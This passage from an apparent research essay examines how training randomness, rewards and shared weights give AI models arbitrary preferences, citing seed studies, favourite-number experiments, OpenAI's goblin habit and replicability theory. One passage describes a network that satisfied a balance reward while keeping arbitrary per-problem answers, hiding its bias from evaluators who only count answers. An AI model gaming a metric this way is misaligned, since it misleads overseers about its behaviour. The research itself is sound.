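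The preference gap on problem *i* is *u*ᵢ + λ*v*, where *u*ᵢ is specific to that problem, *v* is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common part. With *N* problems, each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/*N* of the training, while every update contributes to *v*. If sampling noise pushes *v* slightly towards one answer, that answer wins more of the votes on problems that are still undecided (those with probabilities between about 21% and 79%), which pushes *v* further. Meanwhile, the agent slowly becomes more confident of its answer to each problem, and the common push has less effect where it is confident. With more problems, this confidence grows more slowly, so the common part has more time to dominate.

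In simulations where every problem started at about 62 to 38 and λ was 0.1, the probability of collapse, meaning that a run gave almost the same answer to every problem, reached one half at about 536 problems. Close to that number, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings didn't. Sampling noise determined the outcome within roughly the first 100 passes through the problems.

Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The ordinary network often collapsed, and did so more often when it trained on more problems. A second version also processed each problem with the two halves swapped and subtracted one score from the other, which cancels any push that is the same for all inputs. It never collapsed. When Ding added a common push back in, the collapse returned, and it occurred in nearly every run if the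 push was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared weights caused the collapse. However, the reward in these experiments was the network's own vote, and a fixed, equal reward for both answers would not set off the same feedback.

Ding also tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding the network for using both answers equally often overall. The network did so, but its accuracy still fell to chance, because its answers followed a pattern that had nothing to do with the sums. An evaluator who only counted answers would have seen no bias, even though the network had a strong and arbitrary preference on each problem.

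### What a training record contains

A developer could keep enough information to trace many of these preferences, but the useful files differ from case to case.

| Source of the preference | Files that would help | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early choices | Seed, log of sampled actions, checkpoints | The individual samples and the exact rounding |
| An earlier model | The weights of the reference policy | The reason that model had the preference |
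| A tie-breaking rule | The source code | Any note that the rule would decide a real choice |
| Other situations | The training data and their order | Which examples moved this preference |

A seed is the most compact record, since it lets the program repeat every random draw. But the run repeats exactly only if the software and hardware also perform the same arithmetic in the same order. A tiny rounding difference can change one sampled action, and from then on the two runs learn from different experiences. Published descriptions often omit the seed. Lochab and colleagues list the hardware, learning rate, group size and many other settings for their language models, but no seed. In Ding's simulations, runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways, so such a list is an incomplete record.

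Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, show roughly when a preference appeared. d'Aliberti and colleagues released theirs along with their code, so other researchers can ask successive versions of a model the same question. Checkpoints don't show which samples caused a change from one version to the next. Training logs could show this, but they typically record averages such as the reward per step, because storing every sampled answer takes far more space.

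An inherited preference is the easiest to check for. If the reference policy already preferred A by 60 to 40, the later training did not create it. To check for a tie-breaking rule, an engineer can read the code, or renumber the actions and train again.

Spillover is the hardest to trace, even with complete records. They show all the data the agent learned from, and in what order, but no entry involves the choice in question, and the effect on that choice may be the sum of thousands of small ones. Ding measured how strongly an update on one problem changed the answers to others before training began, and used this to predict whether most runs would collapse. For a small network on a task with only two answers, the prediction was right in 71% of cases. Some errors arose because training changed the connections between problems that Ding had measured.

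## Do agents trained the same way end up with different preferences?

Tracing a preference through training records is laborious, but an engineer can learn much about its source by retraining the agent with only the random seed changed. If the preference changes, it is idiosyncratic, an accident of the run. If it recurs across many runs, it is a shared bias and must come from something the runs have in common, such as the data or the reward.

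Few researchers can afford this test on a large model, so much of the evidence comes from comparisons that change other things as well. Two companies' models, for example, differ in data, size, reward and seed. If one favours 14 and the other 17, every rerun of either training recipe might reproduce its model's preference, even though the difference may look like individual character.

The number of runs matters too. If each run's preference were decided by a coin toss, three runs would all agree 1 time in 4, but nine would all agree only 1 time in 256.

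### Changing almost nothing

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. For each source of randomness, such as the starting weights, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The networks were right about 90% of the time, and their accuracy varied between runs by only about 0.2 percentage points. Yet two networks that differed only in their starting weights gave different answers for 10.7% of the photographs.

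Other sources of randomness had almost the same effect. The disagreement was 10.6% when only the order of the data changed, and 10.5% when the only difference came from irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. In one test, these irregularities altered the result of a single operation by 0.003%. Developers can switch them off, but this slows training by about 15%.

To find out why such different causes had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points, though both ended close to 90%. Repeating this with other weights produced nearly as much variation between networks as all the ordinary sources combined. Training amplifies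 any difference, however small, so it hardly matters where the difference comes from. Even networks that trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then diverged varied almost as much in accuracy as networks that had differed from the start.

The photographs had right answers, so these disagreements involve mistakes, not preferences. They were also less frequent than they would be if the networks' errors were unrelated. In that case, two networks that were each wrong on 10% of the photographs would disagree on at least 18% of them, so the runs evidently got many of the same photographs wrong. Summers and Dinneen also trained a small language model, and two runs predicted different next words 17.3% of the time. Those disagreements are closer to near-ties, because several words can often follow equally well.

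### New seeds for old biases

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, using three random seeds for each, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. They scored each bias from −1 to +1, based on the difference between a model's answers to a neutral question and to one with a biasing element.

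For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test did.

Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the fine-tuning data, so that each model also learned from the examples meant for the other, again with three seeds. The models' biases mostly resembled those of models with the same pretraining, rather than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples. For example, on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored −0.32 after its original fine-tuning and T5 scored +0.50. Most of the retrained OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever examples they had learned from. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had fine-tuned also grouped by pretraining.

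The grouping is loose, however. On a scale where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues also averaged the biases over their three seeds, and these averages correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models. Some of that gap may come from their use of a training method that needs less compute. They also assume that the seed affects how a bias appears but not the underlying tendency, and three seeds are too few to establish this.

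A larger gap is that they did not repeat pretraining, which is very expensive. Each pretrained model is the product of a single run. If OLMo's negative score arose by accident in that run, every model fine-tuned from it would inherit the accident, and the bias would look shared. It would in fact be shared, but only among the descendants of one run. These experiments therefore locate the source of many biases in the pretrained model without separating its data and design from its luck. (Nor are they about choices between equal options, since a biased answer is often a worse one.)

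### A preference that came back nine times

Small models are cheap enough to pretrain repeatedly. The PolyPythia collection contains several runs of one recipe with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined nine of these runs, each a model with 160 million weights. They gave the models unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the next word should be "Mary". Fully trained models of this family nearly always prefer the right name, but early in training all nine runs preferred the wrong one. At its lowest point, the average run favoured the right name on 27.7% of the sentences.

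Anyone who saw only one of these unfinished models would have found a strong preference with no obvious reason. The model's general ability to predict text did not indicate a problem, since that ability kept improving throughout in the official version of the same model.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the preference to attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Heads that copy the repeated name towards the end of the sentence become active early in training, and a head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. When the researchers replaced the output of the copying heads with a neutral average, the preference for the wrong name weakened. When they gave the partly trained model the fully developed version of the suppressing head, the model gained 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would have brought, depending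 on model size.

This preference was temporary and concerned a question with a right answer, so it was not a near-tie. But it shows that separate runs can produce the same preference, even a strange one, although Summers and Dinneen found that training amplifies small differences. The two abilities apparently developed in much the same order in every run. Older experiments with far simpler agents also gave consistent results. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained agents with four learning algorithms, 100 times each, and each algorithm arrived at the same policy every time. However, the rewards in that problem differed, so there was no tie.

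### Pick a number

Asking a language model for a random number is close to an impossible trial, because every number in the range is an acceptable answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 series of open models for a random number and calculated the probability of each number directly from the models' scores instead of drawing samples, which removes the fast noise entirely. In 15 cases, Ansari could compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with its fine-tuned version.

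Fine-tuning made the choice less even in all 15. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly less than an even share. The fine-tuned version gave it 99.96%.

The table shows the most common favourite in each range. The 33 fine-tuned cases include most models twice, because Ansari tested them with two prompt formats.

| Range | Leading favourite, fine-tuned | Cases that share it | Leading favourite, base | Cases that share it |
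|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

In the two smallest ranges, nearly all the models favour 3 and 7, even though different companies made them with different data and surely different seeds. People also favour 7. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9. The models could have picked this up from human writing.

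In the larger ranges, the models' favourites differ but often overlap. Between 1 and 30, the 15 fine-tuned models in the paired comparison had five different favourites. Seven models favoured 17, three favoured 14, three favoured 15, and one each favoured 23 and 25. Fine-tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest number in a range, and they avoided multiples of 10. The base models already tended to avoid the ends of the range, but they chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict.

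Ansari found no parallel to the avoidance of round numbers in the human studies the paper discusses, but there may be one elsewhere. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) mentions a YouTube channel's informal poll of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular numbers between 1 and 100. Human habits could therefore explain this preference too. But the base models were trained on plenty of human writing and did not show it, so fine-tuning must at least have brought it out.

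The choice between 14, 15 and 17 does not seem to come from the base model's favourite, which remained the favourite after fine-tuning in only three of the 15 pairs. Even strong preferences could disappear. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, more than five times an even share, while the fine-tuned version gave it 0.04% and chose 15 instead. These results suggest that the preferences are not simply inherited from pretraining, although the base models answered a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the change.

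Models from the same developer differ too. The four fine-tuned Qwen3 models, in order of size, favoured the numbers 25, 15, 17 and 17. This is the closest Ansari's data come to a rerun, but it is only a loose comparison because the models differ in size and possibly in how the developer trained them. The data include only one fine-tuned version from each recipe, so they cannot show whether training with a new seed would change the number a model favours.

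### The same weights, a different favourite

Before attributing such differences to the seed, researchers need to rule out differences that arise without retraining. In Ansari's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B favoured 12 with a probability of 81% when it answered freely, but the same model with identical weights favoured 15 with a probability of 99% when the experimenter started its reply with "Answer:".

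The language of the request can have a similar effect. Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for a random number 75,600 times, in seven languages and at six temperatures. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, the models chose 7 far more often than any other number, and three of them did so about 80% of the time. But Llama 3.1 most often chose 8 in Chinese and Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 most often chose 5 in Chinese. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to every request in English but to only 34% of those in Japanese. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the differences to the models' training text in each language. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

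Even rounding can change which number a model chooses. Ansari ran many of the models on two computers that stored numbers in different formats. At temperature zero, the models chose the same number on both computers in 117 of 125 comparisons. In the other eight, the two highest scores were almost equal, and rounding determined which was higher. An evaluator who tested two copies of one model on different machines might wrongly conclude that the copies had been trained differently.

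In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) intervened inside Qwen3-4B to see what such a near-tie depends on. They looked for a single neuron, meaning one of the network's internal values, that could change which integer from 1 to 30 the model picked. For one request, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", increasing one neuron's value just before the answer changed the answer from 17 to 15. The probability of 17 fell from 59.6% to 49.2%, and that of 15 rose from 40.4% to 50.7%.

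Huang and Liu selected this request because the answer changed. They had tried the same intervention on 18 wordings, and it shifted the balance from 17 towards 15 every time, by an average of 0.28 on the scale of the preference gap. This was the only wording with a gap small enough for the shift to change the answer. Its gap was 0.39, or odds of about three to two, while the median across the 18 wordings was 19.8, or odds of nearly 400 million to one. How close a model is to a tie can therefore depend heavily on the wording.

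The effect also outlasted the intervention. Huang and Liu stopped altering the neuron before the model processed the first digit of the answer, which is 1 in both 15 and 17. The model had already stored other internal values that depended on the neuron, and these affected the second digit. When Huang and Liu restored the original stored values in two of the later layers, the answer returned to 17.

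This explains how one internal value can tip the choice, but Huang and Liu leave open why the model leaned towards 17 to begin with. The weights stayed the same throughout, so their result isn't evidence that a slightly different training run would produce a different favourite at a near-tie, although it makes that easy to believe.

Another reason for caution is that the same model's preferences can differ greatly between tests. Qwen3-8B was almost evenly split between 15 and 17 in one of Huang and Liu's tests, with 53% for 15, but gave 17 a probability of about 96% in Ansari's. The prompts and scoring methods differed, but a gap this large between two different models could easily have been mistaken for a difference in character.

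### A preference planted in the prompt

A preference between equal options can also have a cause that is easy to find if one knows where to look. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told language models that the two had the same value but that people preferred one, for instance that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

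Both models in the experiment, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, took the guaranteed amount more often when it was in the currency that people were said to prefer. This tendency was weaker when following it meant accepting less money. The models also came to favor a currency after reading reports that gave no evidence people preferred it, such as that people would rather have 12 Tenits than 11 Tanas.

The experimenters knew what caused the preference because they had written it into the prompt, and they could reverse the preference by swapping the two names. If the same sentence had been in a model's training data, users might have noticed a preference for Tenits and found no reason for it.

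### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a preference of this kind from the first complaints to its source. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

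The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among certain users. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, since a playful style invites odd metaphors. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without the creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

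Goblins also appeared in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, even though training had applied this reward only when the instructions were present. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer through training and found that mentions of the creatures had increased by nearly the same proportion in each. This is spillover, as in the delivery robot example.

OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. A reward makes a word more frequent in the model's answers, developers fine-tune the model on some of those answers, and the model then uses the word even more often. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also part of the habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

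OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to limit these mentions.

The evidence implicating the reward is good, because the comparison was between answers to the same tasks. The account of how the habit spread is less certain, because it rests on a plausible mechanism, the contents of the fine-tuning data, and two trends that rose together. A firmer test would be to repeat the training without the reward and see whether the goblins still appeared, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

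For several months, the model had a consistent preference for goblins, and nobody had identified a reason for it. Someone then found the reward that caused it, which explained the preference without changing the model. Calling a preference "unexplained" therefore describes how far the investigation has got, and does not show whether the preference arose by chance. People outside the company could count how often the model mentioned goblins, but they could not have found the cause, because they had no access to the rewards or to the answers that the model gave during training.

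The reward favoured creatures, but OpenAI does not explain why goblins did so much better than, say, wizards. Perhaps the reward favoured goblins from the start, in which case a second run would probably have produced them too. Or perhaps a few early goblins happened to score well and the feedback loop amplified them, in which case another run would have ended up with a different creature. Comparing successive versions of GPT cannot settle this, because each could inherit the habit from the one before.

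### Reruns that nobody has reported

Models' preferences look less idiosyncratic when the models are compared. In Ansari's comparison of 15 fine-tuned models, gemma-3-4b and six others have 17 as their favourite number, and the rest choose from a very short list. Chance in training can explain at most which number a model favours from that list, and differences in size, data and wording could also explain it. For the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured, the seed seems to affect the strength of a bias more than its direction.

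None of the studies cited here has retrained a language model with different seeds and recorded its choices between equal options. The closest evidence comes from Lochab and colleagues' toy policy, whose preference varied between runs when its correct answers started out equally likely. A language model seldom starts from an exact balance, and five runs of a toy policy can't establish how often retrained language models would prefer different options.

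A simple direct test would be to fine-tune one base model 20 times, changing only the seed, and calculate each version's probabilities for the numbers from 1 to 30, using several wordings and the same number format. If all 20 versions favoured 17, the recipe or the base model would be responsible, but if they split between 14, 15 and 17, the seed would be. Ansari's method needs at most 200 short calculations per model even for a range of 100, so nearly all the computation would go into training. Testing pretraining would require no new training, because the PolyPythia runs already exist. Models that small may often fail to answer with a number, but among those that do, any difference between runs of the same recipe would have to come from chance.

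Robots would be another good subject, because there are often several ways to move an object to the same place. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms with a reward that did not prescribe a strategy. To put a drawer into a cabinet, the arm learned to flip the drawer over repeatedly and push it in without ever gripping it firmly. To attach a table leg, it picked the leg up, pressed it against the table to get a better hold, and then screwed it in. These strategies differ because the tasks differ, so they are not evidence of idiosyncrasy. To test for idiosyncrasy, an experimenter would train many arms on the drawer task alone and count how many flipped the drawer.

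## Can training be designed so that every run makes the same choice?

A developer can make two runs identical by fixing the seed, the order of the data and the hardware's arithmetic, but the second run then only repeats whatever the first settled on by chance. A better training method would produce the same choices even when those details differ. Two lines of theory suggest that no such method exists, though each depends on assumptions that a designer can drop by accepting some drawbacks.

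### Calibrated runs must disagree

Suppose a network is trained many times to label photographs "cat" or "dog", and a fraction *q* of the runs label a particular photograph "cat". If "cat" counts as 1 and "dog" as 0, the label has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*) across runs, and two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.7, the variance is 0.21 and the runs disagree 42% of the time.

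Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proves that such variation is unavoidable if training is calibrated class by class. This means that of the photographs that 70% of runs call cats, 70% really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage. On average, a single run is then wrong about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of these photographs, and two runs also disagree about 42% of them. The two rates match at every other percentage too, so a calibrated training procedure's average error rate equals the rate of disagreement between its runs, and the runs can agree on everything only if they are never wrong.

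The networks that Summers and Dinneen trained fit this well, with an error rate of about 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives how much the measured error rate should vary between runs. The variance on a test with *n* examples is the average error rate divided by 2*n*, plus a usually tiny term for real differences in quality. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely predicted the variation in 511 two-class versions of a standard photograph task.

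But training does not have to be calibrated. Jordan also trained a regularised linear model, a much simpler classifier with a single best solution that every run reaches. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points between runs. The runs make the same predictions even where they are wrong, so they are not calibrated and the theorem does not apply to them.

The theorem is even less relevant to near-ties, because calibration compares a network's answers with the right ones, and a choice between equally good actions has no right answer. Calibration is also a property of large groups of inputs, so it does not imply that runs will make different choices on any particular input.

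In Jordan's data, whether a run classified one difficult photograph correctly was almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. Of 60,000 runs, 36.2% got the first right and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If preferences behave the same way, knowing which option a run favours at one near-tie would reveal little about which it favours at the next. This may not hold in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, with 1,000 runs, the standard deviation in underlying accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.26 on sketches, which the networks had not trained on, so some runs were better at sketches in general.

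### A single coin is enough

The second argument concerns learning from samples, where each run sees different data. In *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*, Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm perfectly replicable if it gives the same answer in nearly every run. They show that no algorithm can do this even when estimating how often a biased coin lands heads.

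Suppose an algorithm sees 100 tosses of a coin and must estimate the chance of heads to within 0.05. For every possible coin, it must also have a standard estimate, meaning one that is this accurate and that it gives in at least two-thirds of runs. In a row of coins whose chances of heads rise from 0.40 to 0.51 in steps of 0.001, 100 tosses barely distinguish one coin from the next, so moving to the next coin changes the probability of any estimate by at most 10 percentage points. The first coin's standard estimate must therefore appear in more than half of runs on the second coin, and so must the second coin's own. Two different estimates can't both appear in more than half of runs, so the two must be the same.

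The same reasoning applies to every coin along the line, so the first and last coins get the same estimate. But no number is within 0.05 of both 0.40 and 0.51. More tosses don't help, because the argument then works with smaller steps.

Two standard answers are enough, however. The algorithm can estimate the chance of heads more precisely than necessary and round the result to a grid. Runs on most coins then give one answer, and runs on coins near a rounding boundary give one of two. For *d* coins at once, Dixon and colleagues prove that *d* + 1 answers are both necessary and sufficient. In *The Price of List Replicability*, Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026) calculate that this consistency takes about *d* times as many tosses as ordinary estimation, ignoring logarithmic factors.

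If action A gradually improves from slightly worse than action B to slightly better, an agent that always picks one of them must switch from B to A at some point. Near that point, small differences in the data lead some runs to choose A and others to choose B. A designer can make the agent switch before or after the two actions are equally good, but can't eliminate the switch.

Runs can avoid this problem by sharing random numbers. If they all shift the rounding grid by the same random amount, a boundary seldom falls close to the true value, so runs with different data usually round the same way. For ten coins and a 1% chance of failure, the method of Dixon and colleagues needs only ten shared random bits, but it needs many more tosses.

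*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) applies this idea to agents. Two runs that use the same internal random numbers but gather separate experience of the environment should end with the same policy. This is harder than estimating a coin's bias because an agent's early experience affects what it tries next. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) deals with this by separating exploration from the final decision, so the agent need not explore the same way each time. Two developers who use different random numbers could still end up with agents that have different preferences.

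### How many policies can one recipe produce?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea of a short list of answers to agents. A recipe is list replicable with list size *k* if, for every problem, there is a list of at most *k* good policies from which nearly every run's final policy comes. The list may depend on the problem but not on the data that a run happens to see. (A stronger version also limits the sequence of policies that the agent tries during training.)

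Let *S* be the number of states the environment can be in, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps. The table gives the bounds for the final policy, with an example of 30 states, two actions and 20 steps.

| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All possible policies | *A*^(*SH*) | about 4 × 10^180 |
| Longest list that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can need | (*SH* + 1)(*SAH* + 1) | 721,801 |
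| Shortest list that any algorithm can guarantee | *SA*(*H* − ⌈log_*A* *S*⌉ − 3) / 3 | 240 |

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must come very close to the best possible reward and almost never fail. In the example, the policy's reward must be within 1/2,400 of the best, and the algorithm may fail in at most one run in 1,201.

The minimum of 240 policies describes the worst case. For any such algorithm, there is some problem on which its runs spread over at least that many policies, but this does not make differences between runs inevitable on every problem. When one action is clearly better in every state, enough data will lead nearly every run to the same policy.

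### Eight nearly equal choices

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the spread with a chain of eight steps. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48. Any failure ends the attempt, and the agent earns the reward only if it succeeds at all eight steps. Before choosing a policy, the agent tries each action 40 times at each step.

In 40 trials of each action, the better one succeeds 20.8 times on average and the worse one 19.2 times. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the worse action looks better about 36% of the time (counting half of the exact ties). An agent that always picks the better-looking action therefore makes the right choice at all eight steps in about 0.64⁸, or 3%, of runs. Choosing correctly at every step is still the most likely of the 256 possible policies. In 500 runs, Zhang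 and colleagues counted 168 different policies.

More data would reduce the spread. With about 1,900 trials of each action at each step, 95% of runs would choose correctly throughout. If the difference between the actions were a tenth as large, reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many trials. If the actions were exactly tied, no amount of data would be enough.

### A tolerance and a fixed order

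Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a planner that lists the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a set tolerance of the highest, rather than the one with the highest estimate. At an exact tie, the planner always takes the first action on the list, provided that the estimation errors are smaller than the tolerance.

Runs can still choose differently when the true gap between two actions is close to the tolerance, so the planner draws the tolerance at random. Suppose the first action on the list is worse than the second by 0.010, and a run's estimate of this gap may be off by up to 0.004. Runs with the same tolerance can disagree only if it falls between 0.006 and 0.014. If the tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, this happens 2% of the time. Below that range every run takes the better action, and above it every run takes the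 first on the list. Runs that draw different tolerances can still end up with different policies, so the guarantee is a short list of possible policies rather than a single one.

In the chain experiment, the researchers set the tolerance themselves. Raising it from 0 to 0.03 reduced the number of policies from 168 to 12. However, the fixed order put the better action first at every step, so the rule happened to favour it. With the order reversed, the planner would often have settled on the worse action. An agent that always took the worse action would earn the reward on 0.28% of attempts, compared with 0.53% for the best policy.

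The planner's theoretical guarantee is too loose to be much help here. It limits the loss to the tolerance times the number of steps, plus an allowance for estimation error. Even without estimation error, a tolerance of 0.03 over eight steps allows a loss of 0.24, far more than the best policy can earn.

A second experiment avoids the problem with the order. An agent crossed a five-by-five grid by moving right or up, and the slightly better direction alternated from square to square. The number of different policies in 500 runs fell from 465 with no tolerance to 160 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 56 at 0.02. Many of these policies differed only on squares that the agent never reached. The number of routes the agent took fell from 64 with no tolerance to five at 0.02, and the share of runs that followed the most common route rose from 9% to 89%.

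Zhang and colleagues also tried the planner with standard learning algorithms on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A larger tolerance made the agents' scores more stable but lower. In an Atari game, a tolerance that shrank during training raised the score by more than 10%. The researchers measured scores and did not count policies, so these results are weak evidence that the agents made the same choices.

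The grid experiment shows that a fixed order can greatly reduce differences between runs, but each run is still biased. Without a tolerance, half of the runs might favour left at an exact tie and half right, so the average bias would be zero. With a tolerance and "left" first on the planner's list, every run goes left and has a bias of +1. The designer has replaced an accidental bias with a chosen one, which is at least easier to document and predict.

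### Treating relabelled options alike

Another approach uses the fact that names such as "left" and "lever 3" are often arbitrary. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) wanted agents from separate training runs to cooperate without practicing together. In one of their games, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

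An agent that trains with a copy of itself, a method called self-play, soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1. But an agent from another run may settle on a different lever. If all nine are equally likely, two agents from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average.

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, trains the agent with a partner whose view of the problem has randomly shuffled labels. The shuffling can swap the nine equal levers with one another but not with the tenth. A player who pulls one of the nine can now expect a reward of only 0.11 during training too, while one who pulls the tenth can expect 0.9. Every successful run therefore chooses the tenth lever, without a shared seed or a fixed order, though the reward is slightly smaller.

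This works because the tenth lever is different. If all ten levers pay 1, every policy scores 0.1 under other-play, whether it always pulls lever 3 or picks at random. Training then neither rewards a shared convention nor penalises a favourite lever, so a run may still drift towards one. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) uses other-play for agents that guess between two options, and concludes that it prevents them from arbitrarily preferring one. The shuffling would guarantee this only if it continued when the agents were used after training, so that a favourite label referred to each option equally often.

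A designer can also build the symmetry into the network, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) does. Such a network gives equivalent levers equal probabilities, whatever its weights. If the program always took the highest-scoring action, it would need a rule for breaking ties, and choosing the lowest-numbered of the tied actions would reintroduce the bias.

Symmetry alone does not always determine a single policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose one if they don't. Other-play teaches them to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can score again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either convention gives an average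 total of 0.5 when both players follow it. But if one player comes from a run that learned to repeat and the other from a run that learned to switch, they always choose different levers after a match, and their average total is −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function to make the runs agree. Each developer trains several candidate policies. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to every possible course of the game, and the developer keeps the policy with the highest average. If training finds the two conventions equally often, four candidates will include the winning one 94% of the time. With up to 32 candidates, policies from separate runs scored close to the best possible when playing together in both games tested.

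Treutlein and colleagues still find this solution unsatisfactory. The tie-breaking network is itself an arbitrary convention that developers must agree on in advance, and other-play was supposed to make such agreement unnecessary. They would prefer a reason that people might find independently, such as that repeating a successful choice is simpler than switching.

Agreement that comes from the training method can survive changes in the code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 22 implementations of other-play, using eight seeds for each, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Partners from the same implementation but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different implementations scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment covered one game and one underlying learning algorithm,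 and it measured how well the agents cooperated, which does not require them to make the same choice at every tie.

### Averaging several runs

A developer could also train many agents and combine them into an ensemble. In classification, this can make the answers much more consistent. For the photograph that 60.7% of Jordan's runs classified correctly, a majority vote of 101 runs would be right about 99% of the time. This does not contradict Jordan's theorem, because the ensembles as a group are no longer calibrated. They would agree almost unanimously, even on photographs that most runs get wrong.

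When actions are nearly tied, the result depends on how the developer combines the runs. Suppose the runs' preference gaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often a typical agent, one standard deviation from the mean, would take its favoured action.

| Agent | Share for its favoured action |
|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 73% |
| Average of 100 runs' scores, at temperature 1 | 52.5% |
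| Average of 100 runs' scores, at temperature zero | 100% |
| One of 100 runs, picked at random for each decision, at temperature zero | 55% |

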